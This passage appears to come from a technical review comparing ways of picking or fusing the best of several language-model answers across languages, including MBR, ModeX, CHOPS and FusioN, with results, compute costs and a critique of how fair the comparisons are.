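The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. For open-ended prompts, Khairi and colleagues tested likelihood only on m-ArenaHard, where perplexity also did poorly, and they compared the results with the greedy answer, which is harder to beat than a random sample.

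Perplexity selection needs one model pass per answer, the same as a reward model of equal size. The 2B reward model gave larger gains on both benchmarks, so perplexity is worth trying only where no reward model works. The best model for computing perplexity also varied. For Qwen's answers, Gemma was better in Hindi and Llama was better in Arabic.

### Choosing the answer that agrees with the others

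Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection treats the other candidates as stand-ins for a reference answer. With u(y, y′) as the score of candidate y when y′ is the reference, it returns

ŷ = argmax over y of (1/(N − 1)) Σ u(y, y′), summing over the other N − 1 candidates y′.

The simplest choice of u is word overlap. Khairi and colleagues used the number of neighbouring token pairs that two answers share, divided by the number of different pairs in the two together. With whole words as tokens, three short answers on cats and birds compare as follows:

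| Candidate | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | Overlap with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Cats hunt small birds" | – | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| B: "Most cats hunt small birds" | 0.75 | – | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| C: "House cats hunt at night" | 0.17 | 0.14 | – | 0.15 |

MBR returns A. No model has scored A for truth or helpfulness, and MBR would still return A if A and B contained the same mistake.

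Word overlap gained 5.6 points in English and nothing in the other six languages. Khairi and colleagues suspect that quality varies more outside English, so the most typical answer is less likely to be good. But the English gain is only 1.4 standard errors from zero and came almost entirely from Aya Expanse (10.4 points, against 0.8 for Qwen3), so the method may do very little in any language.

*ModeX* develops the same idea for cases where no evaluator is available. Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, proceed in three steps:

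1. Measure the overlap between every two answers in single words, word pairs and word triples, and add the three scores. The result is a network in which similar answers have strong links.
2. Split the network in two where the links are weakest, and keep the larger group. Repeat until no clean split remains.
3. Return the answer with the strongest total links to the rest of its group.

The first two steps keep ModeX from picking a compromise between two different kinds of answer. If three answers recommend a train and two recommend a bus, ModeX picks a typical train answer. A faster version, ModeX-Lite, compares unfinished answers every 100 tokens and stops generating the outliers.

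Choi and Li tested the method on English summaries, code and mathematics. These are the results for a Llama model on two of the tasks:

| Method | Summaries, word overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-L) | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 21.3 | 38.8% |
| ModeX, 4 samples | 22.0 | 43.0% |
| ModeX, 16 samples | 22.7 | 49.3% |
| Reward model, 16 samples | 22.3 | 63.0% |

ModeX matches the reward model only on summaries, where both the selection and the evaluation measure word overlap. Results for a Qwen model show a similar pattern but are less certain, because the published table has identical figures for ModeX and perplexity selection in five of the seven columns, which looks like a copying error.

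ModeX has no multilingual results, and the near-zero result for word-overlap MBR outside English is a poor sign. Overlap should also be less informative in languages with many word endings, where two answers can make the same point but share few exact words. Choi and Li acknowledge that ModeX can reject a good paraphrase and that it reinforces any error the generator makes often. When no usable reward model or judge is available, ModeX is reasonable to try, with greedy decoding as the baseline.

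### A judge in place of word overlap

A judge can score each candidate using another candidate as the reference. Scoring every candidate against every candidate takes N² calls, or 25 for a pool of five.

The best evidence that this helps a judge comes from Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*. They drew 30 answers to each English prompt and scored them with a 7B judge, Prometheus 2. Scoring each answer alone raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers by an average of 1.74 points over greedy decoding, while using the other candidates as references raised it by 3.62 points. Word-overlap MBR gained 1.33 points, and always choosing the longest answer lost 3.51.

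Other judges showed the same pattern. On a second benchmark, scored from 1 to 10, selection by Llama-3 70B gained 0.06 points when the model scored each answer without references and 0.41 with them. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a reference makes judging easier and that averaging many scores cancels out individual mistakes. Another likely reason is that averaging over 29 references separates answers that would otherwise tie for the top score, the problem described earlier for prompted judges.

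That explanation matters for the comparison with reward models because they rarely give tied scores. An ordinary reward model cannot take a reference answer as input, so Wu, Fernandes and colleagues left reward models out of their main comparison. Their results show that MBR is a better way to use a prompted judge, but not that it is better than a reward model.

Khairi and colleagues made that comparison, with Command A, a 111B general model, as the judge. On the development prompts, MBR was about a point ahead of the reward model in both language groups. On the test prompts, it was 3.4 points behind in English and 2.2 points behind in the other languages. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, so the extra computation has no demonstrated benefit.

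### Evidence in another language

Cross-lingual MBR, or X-MBR, adds better reference answers. For a Japanese prompt, the steps are:

1. Draw the usual five answers in Japanese.
2. Tell the same generator to answer the prompt in English, and draw three more answers.
3. Have the judge rate each Japanese answer from 1 to 10 against each of the eight answers.
4. Return the Japanese answer with the highest total.

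The system uses the English answers only as evidence of what a good answer contains and never returns them. This assumes that the generator is more reliable in English. With N candidates and M extra answers, the method generates N + M answers and makes N × (N + M) judge calls, which is 40 here.

Some of the gain could come from having more references in any language, so Khairi and colleagues also tried adding three answers in the original language. Outside English, the gain over greedy decoding was 8.1 points with no extra answers, 9.7 with three in the original language, and 12.9 with three in English. Extra answers in randomly chosen languages gave 9.5, so English seems to matter more than variety. For English prompts, adding Chinese answers raised the gain from 7.2 to 17.6 points, but the gain on the test prompts was only 11.4.

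English evidence beat same-language evidence by 3.2 points, which is at most about one and a half standard errors. All the target languages were well resourced. Khairi and colleagues suggest that X-MBR could be more useful in languages a model does not support, where its English answers would be much better than its answers in those languages. This is plausible but untested. English evidence could also favour answers that suit English-speaking readers, especially on prompts about local customs.

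### One call with a checklist

Checklisted one-pass selection, or CHOPS, needs only one judge call. The judge receives the prompt and all the candidates, with instructions in English. It writes a list of questions that a good answer to this prompt should satisfy, compares the candidates against the list, and returns the number of the best one.

Khairi and colleagues describe the checklist as essential, but their evidence is weak. When the judge used it, the gain from the judge's choices fell from 9.0 to 6.8 points in English and rose from 5.3 to 7.1 in other languages, and both changes are within the noise.

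On the test prompts, CHOPS did better than the reward model outside English, by 3.7 points. When min-p removed unlikely tokens during sampling, its lead shrank to 1.7 points (12.8 against 11.1). The comparison also came out in its favour when Command A selected among its own answers:

| Selecting from five Command A answers | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model (best-of-N) | 1.6 | 7.5 |
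| CHOPS | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| X-MBR | 7.6 | 10.4 |

This result is useful because the judge is no longer a much stronger model than the generator. But the lead of roughly 3 points outside English is at most about one standard error.

The methods rank differently when the opponent is Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of the greedy answer. In languages other than English, the two 8B generators' plain win rate rose by an average of 6.4 points with the reward model, 5.0 with CHOPS and 6.8 with X-MBR. In English, the reward model was ahead of both. These results alone give no reason to choose CHOPS over a reward model.

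Pool size also affects which method works better. CHOPS, the one-call method mentioned earlier, outperformed the reward model with 5 to 15 answers but fell behind in larger pools. Twenty answers of 500 tokens make a 10,000-token prompt, and the judge has to distinguish all of them. A reward model reads each answer separately, so a larger pool doesn't make any individual answer harder to score. The crossover was observed with only one generator, Aya Expanse 8B, so 15 is only a rough boundary.

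CHOPS also depends on a capable judge. After preliminary tests with M-Prometheus, the smaller multilingual judge discussed earlier, Khairi and colleagues concluded that they needed a larger model to improve on the generator's own answers. Training may reduce the size required. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) proposes ways to train small reasoning models to compare candidates in one prompt, but its training rewards require answers that can be marked correct or incorrect.

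### Writing a new answer from the candidates

All the methods so far return one of the candidates, so the result can't be better than the best candidate. FusioN, from *Making, not Taking*, removes that limit. A large model, the fusor, reads the prompt and all the candidates, writes a short comparison of their strengths and weaknesses, then writes a new answer that combines the best parts. If one candidate gives a clear explanation and another has the only correct example, the new answer can include both.

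Khairi and colleagues compared FusioN with best-of-N on the same five samples, using Command A as the fusor and their in-house multilingual reward model to choose the best-of-N answers. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 languages, FusioN's win rate was higher than best-of-N's by an average of 3.8 points for Command A's answers and 8.0 points for Aya Expanse 8B's. With Command A's answers, FusioN did worse than best-of-N in Arabic and Chinese.

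FusioN also needs fewer samples than best-of-N. It raised the win rate by about 6 points with two samples, while best-of-N needed about four for the same gain. In a presentation at ICLR 2026, Khairi and colleagues recommended replacing best-of-N with FusioN.

The larger gain for Aya Expanse may come from the fusor's own knowledge rather than from the candidates, since the fusor is 14 times the size of the generator. To test this, Khairi and colleagues matched strings of characters between the fused answers and the candidates, and traced more than 80% of the fused text to the candidates. But they mention no minimum length for a match, and two independent answers to the same question share many short strings, so the 80% is probably too high.

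Another result suggests that FusioN works best when the candidates come from different models. In a test of training data, its answers beat Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65.4% of the time when five different models each supplied one candidate, compared with 61.0% for best-of-N. When all five candidates came from DeepSeek-V3, a setup closer to ordinary best-of-N, the figures were 59.0% and 58.9%, so fusion had almost no advantage. Those candidates may have been very similar, since the experiment used a low temperature of 0.3 to generate data elsewhere.

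*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* cites earlier work in which models asked to combine answers often just copied one of them. Copying is harmless if the model copies the best candidate, but it makes fusion a compute-heavy form of selection.

**Training on fused answers.** A 111B model trained on FusioN's answers won 46.3% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 43.8% for the same model trained on best-of-N's choices. Fused answers gave the higher win rate in all 11 languages, with gains from 0.2 points in Japanese to 5.3 in English. A 7B model did not benefit. Against the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 17.1% of comparisons when trained on fused answers and 17.8% when trained on best-of-N's choices.

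A related experiment gives some evidence on less-resourced languages. On geography questions, training on fused answers gave higher accuracy than training on answers selected by best-of-N in Swahili (58.0% against 53.6%) and Thai (31.3% against 28.5%), although Command A officially supports neither language. Training on fused answers gave lower accuracy in Hindi (48.0% against 49.6%).

FusioN has several weaknesses:

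- **Small fusors do badly.** Khairi and colleagues tried models from 4B to 111B. The smaller ones were more useful for scoring candidates than for combining them, and moving from a 27B fusor to the 111B one added 5.5 points.
- **It is slightly worse at mathematics.** Best-of-N was more accurate in six of seven languages on grade-school problems. A solution assembled from two different methods can easily contain a contradiction.
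- **English may benefit more.** With Command A's own answers, the advantage over best-of-N was 9.6 points in English and averaged 3.2 elsewhere. With Aya Expanse the pattern reversed, at 4.0 and 8.4 points.
- **Some answers are in the wrong language.** This affected 1.1% of fused answers in the geography data, which Khairi and colleagues think may be due to the English instructions. The rate for best-of-N was almost the same, at 0.95%.
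- **The fusor reads untrusted text.** It tends to use slightly more from the first candidates it sees, and a candidate that contains instructions could influence the final answer.

The language check described earlier therefore has to run again on the fused answer, since checking the candidates is no longer enough.

### What each method costs

The number of calls can be misleading, because one call to a 111B judge takes far more computation than five calls to a small reward model. The estimates below use the previous section's example, in which an 8B model writes five answers of 500 tokens each. They assume a 111B judge writes 100 tokens for each MBR comparison, 300 for CHOPS and 700 for FusioN.

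| Method | Model calls after sampling | Total computation, relative to one unscored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, word-overlap MBR or ModeX | 0 | 5 times |
| Best-of-N, 2B reward model | 5 | 6 times |
| Best-of-N, 70B reward model | 5 | 49 times |
| CHOPS | 1 | 83 times |
| FusioN | 1 | 94 times |
| MBR with a judge | 25 | 770 times |
| X-MBR | 40, and three extra answers | 1,230 times |

On the same scale, a single answer from the 111B model takes 14 units of computation. A developer who can run Command A could have it answer the prompt directly, using about a sixth of the computation that CHOPS needs with an 8B model's answers. The direct answer would probably also be better.

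CHOPS and FusioN make more sense when the large model is also the generator, because reading five of its own answers and writing a checklist takes only slightly more computation than generating the answers. FusioN has another advantage in a chat product because, once the comparison is finished, the system can show the fused answer as the model writes it.

Cheaper judges could change these figures. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, was a competitive judge at lower cost. Those evaluations were mainly in English, and the paper also cites an earlier finding that judges give inconsistent verdicts on the same content in different languages.

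### Whether the comparison is fair

The case for judge-based selection over reward models rests largely on two papers from Cohere, the company that makes Command A. Their comparisons change both the selection method and the model that applies it. In the first paper, Khairi and colleagues compare a 111B multilingual judge with a 70B reward model that they chose for its score on an English benchmark. A stronger multilingual reward model might have closed the gap of 2 to 4 points.

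The second paper compares FusioN with a stronger reward model, which has 87.6% accuracy on M-RewardBench against 84.5% for Command A. FusioN still did better, but because the fusor also rewrites the text, the result doesn't show that Command A is better at recognising a good answer. A useful control would be to have Command A revise one answer without seeing the others.

The evaluation may also favour a judge, because GPT-4o compares two finished answers and Command A is prompted to make much the same kind of assessment when selecting an answer. Khairi and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison suits an evaluation by pairwise win rate. But the 70B reward model is linked to GPT-4o through its training data, so the bias could favour either method. Neither paper includes ratings from native speakers for these comparisons.

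Reward-model selection remains the better choice in several situations:

- The system has a small budget per prompt, or users are waiting. A 2B reward model adds little computation, while a judge has to write hundreds of tokens before the system can return anything.
- The pool has more than about 15 answers.
- The prompts are mostly translation or mathematics. With five samples, the reward model gained more than CHOPS and X-MBR in translation for both 8B generators, and it was usually at least as good in mathematics.
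- The target language is one in which large general models write poorly. Khairi and colleagues consider best-of-N the safer choice than FusioN for lower-resource languages, though a reward model needs testing there too.
- The returned text has to be an answer that the generator actually wrote, for example because the developer has tested that model's safety and not the fusor's.

CHOPS is the first alternative to test if a large multilingual model already generates the answers and the pool has about five candidates. It can choose from the same saved pools as the reward models in the selection test described earlier, and native speakers need to read answers only for the prompts where CHOPS and the reward model choose differently.
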